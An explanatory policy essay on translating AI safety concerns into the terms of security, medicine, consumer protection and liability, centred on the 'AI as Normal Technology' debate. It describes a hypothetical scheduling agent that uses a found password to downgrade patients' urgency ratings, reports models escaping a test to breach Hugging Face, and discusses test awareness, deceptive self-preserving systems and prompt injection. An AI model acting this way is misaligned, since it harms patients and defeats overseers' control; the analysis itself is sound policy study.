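# Should AI safety concerns be translated into the policy terms of software security, healthcare and consumer protection?

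## What it means to translate AI safety concerns into existing fields

AI safety is the study of how to prevent artificial intelligence systems from causing harm. Over the past decade, its researchers have developed a vocabulary, including terms such as misalignment and loss of control, that few regulators, judges or insurers use. Software security, safety engineering, medicine, consumer protection and product liability are older fields that deal with dangerous technology every day, and each has its own concepts, officials and remedies. People who work on AI policy disagree about whether to restate concerns about advanced AI in the language of these fields, and about what would be lost by doing so.

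Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent, a system that takes many steps towards a goal with little human direction, to fill its scanner schedule. The agent is allowed to read referrals and book slots. It finds an administrator's password in a shared document, logs in with it, and lowers several patients' urgency ratings so that the week's bookings fit. It does this without being told to, and nobody notices for ten days.

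An alignment researcher would call this misalignment because the agent pursued a full schedule, which is not what the hospital wanted. She would read the agent's written reasoning, rerun the task many times with small changes, and check whether the model behaves differently when it appears to be under observation. If the fault is in the model, the developer has to retrain it or withhold it, because every other customer has the same problem.

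The hospital's head of information security would see a breach, because the agent used someone else's credentials to open a field it had no right to change. The access log is enough to establish that, and the agent's reasons hardly matter. She would change the password, cut the agent's permissions and notify whoever the law requires.

A medical regulator would first ask whether the company sold the agent only for booking or for deciding who goes first, because a product's intended use determines what its maker had to test. The regulator would also ask for trial results on comparable patients and reports of similar events at other hospitals. It could suspend approval until the maker ran a new trial.

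A patient whose scan came too late could sue over a defective product. To win damages, she would need to show that she was injured and that a defect in the design or the warnings caused the injury. If the maker had advertised that its agent never exceeds its permissions, a consumer protection agency could also act against the advertisement.

All four descriptions are accurate, but they differ in scope. The breach ends when the password changes, the lawsuit requires an injured patient, and the medical approval covers a declared use. A diagnosis of misalignment, the hardest of the four to prove, is a claim about what the same model would do in other settings, including ones nobody has tried.

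AI developers already describe the same events in the language of both security and alignment. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models compromised another company's systems and that their actions were "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". Anthropic titled a document "An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents" (cited in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, 2026).

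### Three separate claims

People arguing about translation tend to conflate three ideas that can be accepted or rejected separately. Translation of wording means describing an AI risk in the terms of an existing field so that its officials and courts can act on it. Translation of institutions means giving the risk to an existing regulator, court or standards body instead of a new one. Full reduction is the claim that the terms of existing fields can describe everything important about AI risks.

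AI policy proposals already commonly use wording from existing fields. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026), a computer analysis of the topics in such proposals, found one cluster of language about unfair and deceptive trade practices and another about secure-by-design software.

Using the terms of existing fields does not require reducing every AI safety concern to them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, includes a note that "translates" technical research into policy areas. Under mental health and consumer protection, the note calls for real-world trials with a cautious, graduated rollout, "as in clinical trials". A companion report on agents opens its list of ten principles with least privilege, the security rule that a program should have only the access its task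 requires. Yet the note gives loss of control a separate heading instead of folding it into consumer protection or agent reliability. That heading covers tests that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested, and ways of checking the AI systems that developers now use to supervise other AI systems.

*What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, from the US think tank Institute for Security and Technology, also applies an old scale of warning levels from intelligence analysis to a new concern, loss of control over AI. The scale runs from 0 for normal operation to 5 for a "fundamental compromise of control mechanisms".

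Using familiar policy terms is also different from relying on existing institutions. In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, the law professor Klonick (2026) wants incident reporting, independent audits, liability and security standards, all familiar tools, and says that none of them requires a belief that models are about to go rogue. But she says most existing and proposed AI rules do not apply to what developers do inside their own laboratories, so she wants Congress to create new duties. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, instead applies a concept from AI safety through an existing institution, by requiring developers to report certain incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) quotes one kind of reportable incident from the statute, in which a model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier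 developer".

Full reduction has fewer defenders. Obsidian Security's *The Frontier Models Were Doing Their Jobs* comes close, denying that two laboratory incidents in 2026 involved any alignment failure and blaming misconfigured access. But it covers only those two incidents, and the best-known sceptics of AI catastrophe have not extended its conclusion to AI in general. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote "AI as Normal Technology", agreed with their opponents that alignment is unsolved and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned.

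### The basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the models that qualify change within months. An agent combines such a model with tools and permissions. The Singapore glossary describes an agent as an AI that makes plans, adapts over several uncertain steps, and acts on its surroundings by creating files, using the web or delegating to other agents. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, notes in its *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) that the term has no agreed definition. The distinction between model and agent matters for translation because a security team mostly works on the permissions and software around the model, while an alignment researcher works on the model itself.

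An AI system is misaligned when it pursues something its developer or user did not intend. This definition doesn't specify whose intention counts. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) notes that some people use "alignment" to mean agreement with a particular user, while others mean agreement with society's values. In the hospital, the developer, the managers and the patients might each have wanted something different from the agent.

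*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) defines safety as protection against unintended harm and security as protection against an adversary. It counts misaligned objectives as a safety problem, along with software bugs. In the forum post *For Policy's Sake*, a lawyer who comments on EU rules instead says that safety protects people from AI and security protects AI from people. An agent that breaks into a system fits neither distinction well, because it acts as an attacker would but no human attacker is involved. The lawyer's post defines security in terms of malicious humans, for example, but also lists stopping agents from copying themselves out of their systems under security. Policymakers use the word even more loosely. *AI Security Priorities* notes that "AI security" can refer to cybersecurity or to the national security implications of advanced AI.

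In its plainest sense, loss of control means that people cannot reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), defines it in almost the same way. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, uses a narrower definition, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". Other writers refer to oversight instead of control. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) surveyed the literature and found no common, clear definition.

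Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that the confusion arises because authors who write at length about losing control often do not say what control is. Most of the definitions that Chin and colleagues collect concern control over the AI, which is lost when human oversight fails to constrain it or when it schemes against its overseers. One author they cite replies that people never had such control and so cannot lose it. Chin and colleagues instead define control as people's ability to set plausibly attainable goals that would not come about anyway, and to achieve them reliably.

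According to Chin and colleagues, control has four requirements. Whoever is in control must be able to set and revise goals. There must be a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. The system must have enough capacity to cope with whatever gets in its way, which cyberneticians call requisite variety. And the goals of its parts must agree well enough with the goals of the whole. AI can damage any of these without gaining control of anything. Their example is courts swamped with fake evidence that people made with AI, which leaves the courts less able to do their job.

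Whether the hospital case counts as a loss of control depends on the definition. Staff could have switched the agent off at any time had they known, so the 2026 Safety Report's definition excludes the case, and the EU's probably does too. A definition based on oversight counts it as a loss of control for ten days. Under Chin and colleagues' definition, the hospital lost control of the order in which it scans patients but kept control of most other things.

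Chin and colleagues' definition of loss of control is also the easiest to translate, because it draws on cybernetics and management, and people in hospitals and ministries already think in terms of goals and feedback. But it is broad enough to cover both an airline chatbot that grants discounts against company policy and a takeover by machines. Chin and colleagues respond that control exists at different levels, and that losing it at a low level need not mean losing it higher up. Even so, someone worried about irreversible loss of control needs an additional term for it.

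### How the dispute developed

The early technical literature on AI safety used engineering language that a safety engineer could easily follow. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, discussed "accidents", meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that results from the poor design of real systems. Its running example was a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase because the vase is in the way of the quickest route across the room, or switch off its own vision so that it finds no mess.

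The public language changed in 2023. In May, the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war, and the heads of several leading AI companies signed it. In November, governments met at Bletchley Park in Britain and agreed to support a shared scientific assessment. Politicians were discussing extinction, but the resulting *International AI Safety Report* (2025) kept loss of control under an engineering heading, "malfunctions", next to reliability problems and bias.

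Governments then moved away from the word "safety". At a Paris summit in February 2025, US vice president JD Vance said that the future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety", which *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) treats as a summary of the administration's position. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute the same month. "AI as Normal Technology" appeared in April, as did "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI systems automate AI research and progress accelerates sharply. In *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini argued against defining the field either as a branch of safety engineering or by future catastrophes. They would include any work that aims to reduce harm from AI systems, including work on bias and privacy.

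The argument revived in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped an internal test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Klonick describes one camp that marvelled at the models, another that saw a warning about superintelligence, and a third that blamed OpenAI's engineering. The Foundation for American Innovation published two different readings. In August, its *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) described the breach as one of a long series of technological mishaps that societies learn from. Two weeks later, its *On the Loose* (2026) called the breach an early example of an AI system that has "gone rogue".

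### Where the positions part

Supporters of the normal-technology position hold that ordinary engineering, security and regulatory practice can handle the risks of advanced AI, and that policy should describe the risks in those terms. Critics reply that translating the concerns this way drops the ones that matter most. Others take a middle position and write laws specifically for AI using existing legal tools such as reporting duties, audits and liability. Klonick is between the normal-technology position and the middle one, because she considers the July breach ordinary corporate negligence but still wants new rules for laboratories.

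Existing fields learn from accidents, so their usefulness for AI safety largely depends on whether early failures are small enough to survive and visible enough for someone to notice. The Foundation for American Innovation's August essay uses the Morris worm as its model. In 1988 a student's program infected about 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of the internet, and within weeks the United States announced an emergency response team. But the team began with four part-time workers, and the international network around it took until about 2005 to mature. The essay concedes that nobody has that long now.

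Critics doubt that the warnings will arrive in order. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that within two to ten years AI will begin repeatedly improving itself, and that the resulting systems will disprove current estimates of what AI cannot do. Test awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being evaluated, is already a problem in today's models because it can hide faults from evaluators. The Singapore Consensus reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, saw so much test awareness in Anthropic's Claude 4.6 that it concluded its tests could not give reliable evidence of the model's alignment.

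Whether existing institutions reach the developers is a more factual question, and the evidence so far on internal testing favours those who want new law. Arnold and Llerena examined the incident-reporting laws of California, New York and Illinois and found it unclear whether any of them would have required OpenAI to report the July breach. General law on negligence or computer misuse might still apply, but a case would normally reach court only after someone had been harmed and learned who caused it.

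The remaining disagreement is about whether the concerns left over after translation matter. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds the main concern in several published threat models. In these models, a misaligned system comes to protect its own operation because staying in operation helps with almost any goal, and skills such as deception and long-term planning then let it evade correction permanently. Such a disposition would not show up in access logs or injury claims beforehand. The 2026 Safety Report, using evidence published before December 2025, judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for this scenario. By July 2026, the Singapore contributors described abilities that undermine human control as a major practical challenge to safety testing and as early warnings of loss of control, though what they described is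 still well short of the full scenario.

Narayanan and Kapoor do not dismiss misalignment, but they expect other controls, of the kind existing fields know how to build, to help manage its effects. "AI 2027" agrees for weaker systems but expects those controls to fail for systems that match or exceed the best human experts.

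## The case for treating AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, set out the normal-technology position in "AI as Normal Technology", an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025. They count even technologies as important as electricity and the internet as normal, because the effects of both took decades to arrive and depended on how people and institutions used them.

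Narayanan and Kapoor make three claims when they call AI a normal technology. They describe current AI as a tool, predict that it will remain one for the foreseeable future even as it becomes far more capable, and recommend keeping control of it by ordinary means, without drastic laws or a scientific breakthrough. Someone who accepts the description but doubts the prediction would need a separate reason to accept the recommendation.

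Even sympathisers have questioned the label. Ethan Zuckerman, writing in Prospect in 2025, worried that "normal" implies AI systems behave in understandable ways, when a fault can make a chatbot answer bizarrely for a day. An interviewer for Persuasion suggested to Narayanan in 2026 that anything on the scale of electricity is already fairly abnormal. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) admit that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world, but they wanted to distinguish their view from that of people who treat AI as an exception to history.

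### Slow adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor divide technological change into stages that run at different speeds. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people start using them, and organisations gradually adapt. Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, gives an example from law: a new language model is an invention and a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, but diffusion comes only when many law firms adopt the tool. Models can therefore improve suddenly without causing a sudden change in society. Electric power did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first generating station, until factory owners redesigned their buildings and working practices around the production line.

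Narayanan and Kapoor expect regulation and caution to slow the spread of AI further in dangerous work. Their medical example is a tool for predicting sepsis, made by the health software company Epic. It did well in Epic's own tests, but one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. In hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. Narayanan and Kapoor use this failure to explain why complex models spread slowly in medicine. But many hospitals had already installed the tool when researchers measured how badly it performed, so the example also shows that the safeguards failed to stop a faulty product.

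The two sides disagree about what the adoption figures show. A survey from August 2024 found that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that this use took up between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. In their guide, they add that almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a critique posted on an online forum, replies that such surveys leave out companies' own AI systems and probably miss the heaviest individual users. It says AI now writes about 90% of the code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

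Newer figures partly support each side. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports that the share of US firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up agents, up from 27% a year earlier, while the share reporting any effect on earnings stayed at 37%. Large firms are adopting agents quickly, but most of the economic effect has yet to arrive, as Narayanan and Kapoor predicted.

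Slow adoption does not make AI safe. An attacker, for example, can do harm without waiting for any organisation to change how it works. Narayanan and Kapoor do not claim otherwise, and their guide treats the economic and safety arguments as largely separate, so a person can accept one without the other.

### Races to cut safety

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that regulators know how to end races in which competition pushes careful companies out of the market, as many people fear it will in AI. They say such races are common. Steamboat operators in the nineteenth century, and meatpackers and mine owners into the twentieth, neglected safety because the harm fell on other people. Customers and workers could not easily judge the danger. Regulation ends the race by making companies bear the consequences, through inspections, liability or labelling. Because each industry has its own race, they want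 each industry's regulator to deal with it.

Narayanan and Kapoor's recent example is self-driving cars. Waymo deployed cautiously and leads the field. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and was due to close in 2025. Uber, whose safety culture was notoriously lax, had to sell its self-driving unit. Tesla has also been aggressive and faces lawsuits, though it is still in business. They believe that safety practices caused much of the difference in success. Four companies are weak evidence for this, but it is plausible because a regulator could take a company's cars off the road.

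Narayanan and Kapoor want regulators to concentrate on how people use AI, and they oppose requiring licences to release models. Under that policy, the threat of losing a licence would discipline a company that puts AI in cars, but not the company that trained the general-purpose model.

Social media is a harder case, which Narayanan and Kapoor raise themselves. The algorithms that choose what appears in people's feeds are a kind of AI, and competition from TikTok pushed other companies to rely on them more. Market forces arguably did not align the companies' interests with the public's, and regulators were slow to act. Narayanan and Kapoor offer two explanations. Investigators can usually trace a transport accident to a faulty product, whereas researchers still disagree about which harms social media has caused. Transport regulation has also had more than a century to develop, and people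 did not hold manufacturers responsible for safety in the early decades of the car.

They expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media, and they want governments to gather evidence early. This concession considerably narrows the historical argument. If an agent alters a hospital's records, the access log records what happened, and a regulator can treat the event much like a transport crash. Chatbots' effects on users' mental health are closer to the social media case, and the guide acknowledges that some of them surprised most observers.

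### Why the main defences belong downstream

AI developers try to prevent misuse partly by training their models to refuse harmful requests. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that refusals cannot be the main defence, because whether a task is harmful often depends on facts the model does not have. Their example is a phishing attack on an employee of a large company.

An attacker scans social media profiles for personal information, picks out people who have posted a lot of it, writes them personalised messages, and uses the passwords he collects to exploit their accounts. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, none of these tasks is malicious in itself. The harm comes from combining them, and only the attacker's own program, which connects the steps, contains the whole plan. A model that receives a request for a persuasive email cannot distinguish a marketer from a fraudster, so it cannot refuse the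 attacker without also refusing honest users.

A model could assess requests more accurately if it had more information about its user, such as the user's files. But that access would violate the principle of least privilege and give thieves another way to get personal data. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead focus most of the effort on defences at the point where an attack arrives. Email filters can catch suspicious messages, browsers can block malicious sites, operating systems can prevent unauthorised access, and companies can train their staff. Security teams developed these measures against human attackers, but most also work when a machine wrote the email. For biological weapons, the equivalent is to screen purchases of dangerous materials.

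The argument is convincing for a single request to write an email, but less so for the last step, because using stolen passwords looks suspicious even without context. It also assumes that the attacker divides up the work. An agent that runs the whole campaign has access to the plan, which gives its developer a chance to notice the attack. A careful attacker could still spread the tasks across several models, so downstream defences remain necessary. But monitoring the model becomes more useful as people give agents longer tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor do not oppose training models to refuse, which they say makes misuse harder for casual attackers.

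### Misalignment as a speculative risk

Narayanan and Kapoor would use the same downstream defences against misaligned AI, where there is no human attacker. They accept that AI capabilities are likely to increase indefinitely. In their view, the danger is that more capable systems gain more power and people then lose control of them, so they concentrate on keeping power away from the systems. People who fear superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, concentrate instead on giving such systems safe goals, because they doubt that anyone can keep them from gaining power.

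"AI as Normal Technology" draws most of its methods for controlling AI from existing fields, such as circuit breakers that stop a system when it crosses a safety threshold. It also credits AI safety research with new methods, such as using one model to judge another's proposed actions.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the risk may really be zero and research could show that it is. They put it in the same category as the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Whether the asteroid would hit was already more or less determined, and further measurements resolved the question. An estimate that nuclear war has a 10% chance of happening in the next decade is different, because the outcome depends on events that nobody can observe yet.

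Narayanan and Kapoor think the risk may be zero partly because organisations extend trust gradually. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owner would shut it down long before giving it anything important to do. A deceptive system could behave well until it had enough power to cause harm. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that researchers have already observed some deception in leading models, but they regard it as an important engineering problem. Developers can examine a model's internals and use other AI systems to detect deception, and downstream defences remain if detection fails.

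*AI is Not Normal Technology* disputes both the classification of AI as a normal technology and the account of how trust grows. It compares AI risk to nuclear war, because the outcome depends on billions of decisions about deployment, and points out that the US armed forces already use AI widely. It also argues that a small chance of an enormous catastrophe deserves priority. Narayanan and Kapoor reject such calculations because there is no record of similar events from which to estimate the chance, and forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude.

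Calling a risk speculative does not settle how much to do about it. Astronomers kept watching the asteroid YR4 because it had a 2% chance of hitting Earth, and Narayanan and Kapoor likewise want governments to fund research that reduces uncertainty about AI. But tests of AI models are much harder to trust than observations of an asteroid, because a model can recognize that it is being tested and change its behavior.

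### Resilience instead of restriction

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (May 2026), the journalist Derek Thompson praises the 2025 essay and then asks what would follow if it was wrong. He accepts that the economic evidence so far looks normal. Growth is average, US unemployment is below 5%, and employment of radiologists is rising even though their jobs once looked vulnerable. But he objects to the essay's argument about safety. In Narayanan and Kapoor's summary, he argues that AI gains capabilities that even its developers do not know about, and that this justifies "extraordinary" rules to keep companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

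Their reply, "Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?", also appeared at the Knight First Amendment Institute that month. It gives three marks of an extraordinary intervention. The government acts on anticipated harms instead of ones that have occurred. It restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose product a criminal might misuse. And it bypasses normal lawmaking, for example by declaring an emergency. These are matters of degree, and Narayanan and Kapoor say that precaution is sometimes warranted, but a measure with more of these marks needs a stronger justification. By this standard, voluntary testing before release is a mild measure, and a ban on downloadable models is a severe one.

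They doubt that severe measures would work. Governments were able to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, with great effort, because a bomb needs enriched uranium. AI has no equivalent bottleneck, in their view, because the main techniques are widely known. They estimate that publicly available capabilities trail the most advanced ones by "at most a few months", partly because anyone can download and run open-weight models. A restriction that delays the spread of a capability by a few months would have to become steadily harsher to extend the delay.

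Narayanan and Kapoor offer no measurement for that estimate, and recent scores are not enough to settle it. Artificial Analysis gives the closed model Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 58 on its common index, on its 2026 page *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)*. Xiaomi claimed 46.3 for its open-weight model MiMo-V2.6-Pro, ahead of the other open models it compared, according to SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (2026). There is clearly a gap, but points on a general index do not convert into months, and they are weak evidence of how well a model can attack computers.

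Narayanan and Kapoor also cite two historical precedents, encryption and software that finds security flaws. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software, proposed guaranteeing itself a way to read private messages, and criminally investigated a programmer who had released such software. Courts and later administrations undid most of this, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Fuzzers, which find security flaws by feeding a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to see what breaks it, have outperformed unaided humans for years. They are free to download, and defenders came to rely on them.

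Fuzzers, the second precedent, are closer to AI than encryption is, because encryption mostly protects people, while a tool that finds flaws helps both attackers and defenders. But a fuzzer only finds a flaw, and someone still has to turn it into an attack. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face carried out the intrusion themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that earlier transitions were painful, as when teenagers brought down major websites, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk now.

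Their alternative is resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. For cybersecurity, they want AI-assisted security testing for hospitals and small government offices as well as technology companies, and payments to experts who report flaws. For biology, they want better screening of orders for synthetic DNA and closer tracking of dangerous materials. Resilience is also their best answer to Thompson, although they do not spell it out. A hospital with working backups can recover from an attack that nobody predicted, whereas a regulator can only restrict a capability that someone has identified. This answer fails when harm is too severe or too fast to recover from, as it might be in an engineered pandemic.

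### What depends on slow progress

Some of these arguments depend on AI advancing slowly, or at least spreading slowly. The paperclip robot is safe because its owner sees it fail at an errand before trusting it with more, but an organisation in a hurry can skip that stage. Regulating steamboats and meatpacking also took time, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that regulators might act too late if AI were adopted fast enough. In 2025, though, they had seen no example of rapid adoption in consequential tasks.

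Their guide also says that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when companies develop it. The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face is hard to fit into that account because it began in an internal test, so slower adoption by customers would not have prevented it.

Faster progress weakens the phishing argument much less, because even a more capable model cannot see a plan that an attacker hides from it. But faster progress does affect whether downstream defences are ready. If models improve greatly in a few months, a head start of that length is more useful to a hospital that has to repair its software. The short lag before open-weight models catch up is then a reason to release dangerous capabilities to defenders first, as well as a reason to doubt that restrictions can last. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree, since they say that testing before release could give defenders more time.

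Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence in human control also rests on their 2025 predictions that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. *AI is Not Normal Technology* cites a projection by the Forecasting Research Institute that AI will match the best human forecasters by mid-2027. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found AI nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The persuasion prediction has not clearly failed, because giving to charity is not quite acting against one's own interests, as Narayanan and Kapoor had already noted about an earlier experiment, but it looks considerably less likely to hold than it did.

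The largest uncertainty is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly build better AI systems. In 2025 O'Reilly quoted Narayanan as saying that even this would follow the usual patterns, because the main obstacles lie outside the technology. A more cautious footnote in the guide said that he and Kapoor were more likely to be wrong if it happened. By July 2026, in *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan was defending the framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement, though he still denied that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. AI Futures Project expects that discontinuity within a decade, and Thompson cites Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's estimate of a 60% chance that it arrives by 2028.

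Much of the policy that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend would still make sense if AI turned out not to be a normal technology. Their 2025 essay lists measures that should help whatever happens, including early warning systems, whistleblower protection, mandatory reports of harmful events and more technical expertise in government. It separates these from measures such as promoting open-weight models, which would spread defensive tools but could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They recommend pursuing the riskier measures cautiously and being ready to reverse them. *AI is Not Normal Technology* acknowledges that their conclusions about resilience could still hold even if its criticisms are correct.

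But resilience needs governments to pass laws, spend money and coordinate many agencies. In their May 2026 reply, Narayanan and Kapoor call the US record on this underwhelming. They had yet to see concrete federal action even on transparency and auditing, which people on both sides support.

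## Advanced AI in the terms of software security

Most of the downstream defences that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on come from software security. The field is an obvious place to start translating AI risks because AI models run on ordinary computers and AI companies already employ security teams.

Security work usually begins with a threat model, an account of what an organisation needs to protect, who might attack it and how they could get in. For a frontier model, the things to protect include its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. *Threat Modeling for AI* (2025) distinguishes conventional vulnerabilities from AI-based ones, in which an attacker manipulates a model or steals it or its training data. A conventional vulnerability can lead to an AI-based one. For example, an attacker might use an ordinary software bug to insert instructions into the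 text a model reads, a technique called prompt injection, and so affect everyone who relies on the model's output.

The rule of least privilege limits damage whatever its cause. It failed in the hospital example because someone had left an administrator's password in a document that the agent could open. Frontier models also make the rule harder to follow, because customers use them for many different tasks and often can't list in advance the access each task will need.

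### Secure by design

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wants software companies to prevent flaws during development instead of leaving customers to deal with them, an approach it calls secure by design. CISA (2023) issued guidance on this approach in April 2023 and extended it in October to companies that make AI models. The guidance asks manufacturers to take responsibility for their customers' security, to be transparent, and to put senior leaders in charge of the effort.

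In *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*, CISA officials Lai and Spring call AI "a type of software system" and argue that its developers should adopt the standard practices of software security. For example, they recommend that developers list each model and its data in an inventory of software components and give AI flaws public identification numbers.

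Lai and Spring accept that some problems are specific to AI, such as altered inputs that make a self-driving car misbehave. They argue that these matter mainly once the rest of the system is secure, because an attacker who wants to change a model's output can get the same result by breaking into the system it runs on. This is sensible advice for a company that faces attackers, who tend to take the easiest route, but it is less helpful to the hospital because no attacker was involved there.

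Secure by design also depends on removing whole classes of flaw at their source. Healthcare IT News' *CISA launches Secure by Design Alerts* quotes CISA officials asking manufacturers to find the root cause of recurring defects and make "systemic changes". With prompt injection, the root cause is the way language models work. CIRCL's *CWE 1427*, which reproduces an entry from a public catalogue of software weaknesses, explains that developers design these models to treat all instructions as legitimate, so a model often can't tell which ones are malicious. Developers can make such attacks rarer and limit their effects, but on this account they can't eliminate them without changing how the models work.

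The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, raised a broader objection when CISA asked for comments on its approach. The institute's *Response to CISA Request for Information on Secure by Design AI Software* (2024) accepts that AI is software but argues that CISA's principles miss some of AI's dangers. Advanced models are opaque, can have capabilities that nobody anticipated, and have so many uses that their risks are hard to assess. The response also predicted that AI systems would soon start hacking on their own initiative, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026.

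The institute's technical proposal is "provably safe" AI. Software would carry a mathematical proof that it meets a formal specification, and hardware would run only software with such a proof. This could guarantee, for instance, that a chip runs only approved code. But a proof covers only what the specification states, and nobody knows how to formally specify a goal such as treating patients fairly. The institute itself says that the specifications and terminology still need standardising, and that terms borrowed from cybersecurity and safety engineering often lead to misinterpretations when applied to AI.

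The institute also wanted new laws requiring registration of large training runs, licences that depend on independent audits, and strict liability when an AI system facilitates a cyberattack. Strict liability makes a company pay for harm even if it took care. Little of this has happened at the federal level.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, is working on a more detailed translation. It has a catalogue of security controls for ordinary computer systems and is writing "overlays" that adapt them to AI. Its concept paper, quoted in Campus Technology's *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems* (2025), says AI has risks "distinct from traditional software" but that the familiar controls provide a foundation. According to NIST, the overlays focus on confidentiality, integrity and availability, the properties that security teams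 traditionally protect. An agent that alters urgency ratings without permission violates integrity, so the overlays could cover the hospital case. They would fit less well if an agent pursued the wrong goal while staying within its permissions.

NIST does not expect to finish the series until 2027. NIST (2026) planned to publish drafts of an overview and a volume on predictive AI by the middle of 2026, followed by volumes on generative AI, AI developers and finally agents. Another part of NIST, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, asked the public in January 2026 how to secure agents (CADE, *US standards body seeks input on securing AI agent systems*, 2026). One summary of the request, *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*, lists "misaligned objectives" among the concerns, alongside prompt injection. The centre therefore seems willing to treat misalignment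 as a security problem, though the request does not commit it to doing so.

### One flaw, from finder to fix

Developers can't prevent every flaw, so software security also has a routine for handling flaws that outsiders find. In coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the vendor privately, the vendor prepares a patch, and they publish the details once customers can protect themselves. The CERT Coordination Center's *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* describes the process as repeatedly asking what to do with the information and who else to tell, until the answers are "nothing" and "no one". The United States set up the centre as a response team in 1988, after the Morris worm.

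The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme gives each published security flaw a number and a public record, so that people discussing a flaw can be sure they mean the same one. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) describes the programme as voluntary and international, and says that authorised organisations assign the numbers. The list contains about 327,000 records, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026).

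The routine can work well for products that contain AI. A researcher found a prompt injection flaw in GitLab, a service for storing and managing code, and reported it through a bug bounty programme, which rewards people for finding flaws. CIRCL reproduces the resulting CVE record, which attaches the flaw to GitLab's application and lists the affected versions, from 16.0 to just before 17.6.5, with separate cut-offs for two later series. An administrator can check her version, install the update and be reasonably confident that this flaw is gone.

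Suppose the hospital wants to report that its scheduling agent logs in with passwords it happens to find. It would first have to work out whom to tell. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents and found that many AI researchers did not know about the existing options. Some systems accept only vulnerabilities and others only incidents. One of OpenAI's forms has seven fields, while a form from MITRE, the non-profit that maintains the CVE list, has 53.

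If OpenAI had made the model, the hospital's report would probably not lead to a CVE number. OpenAI (2025) assigns these numbers to security flaws in its products, but its policy excludes model behaviour such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training. OpenAI encourages people to report such behaviour through separate channels. It also generally does not assign numbers to flaws on its own servers, where customers have no update to install.

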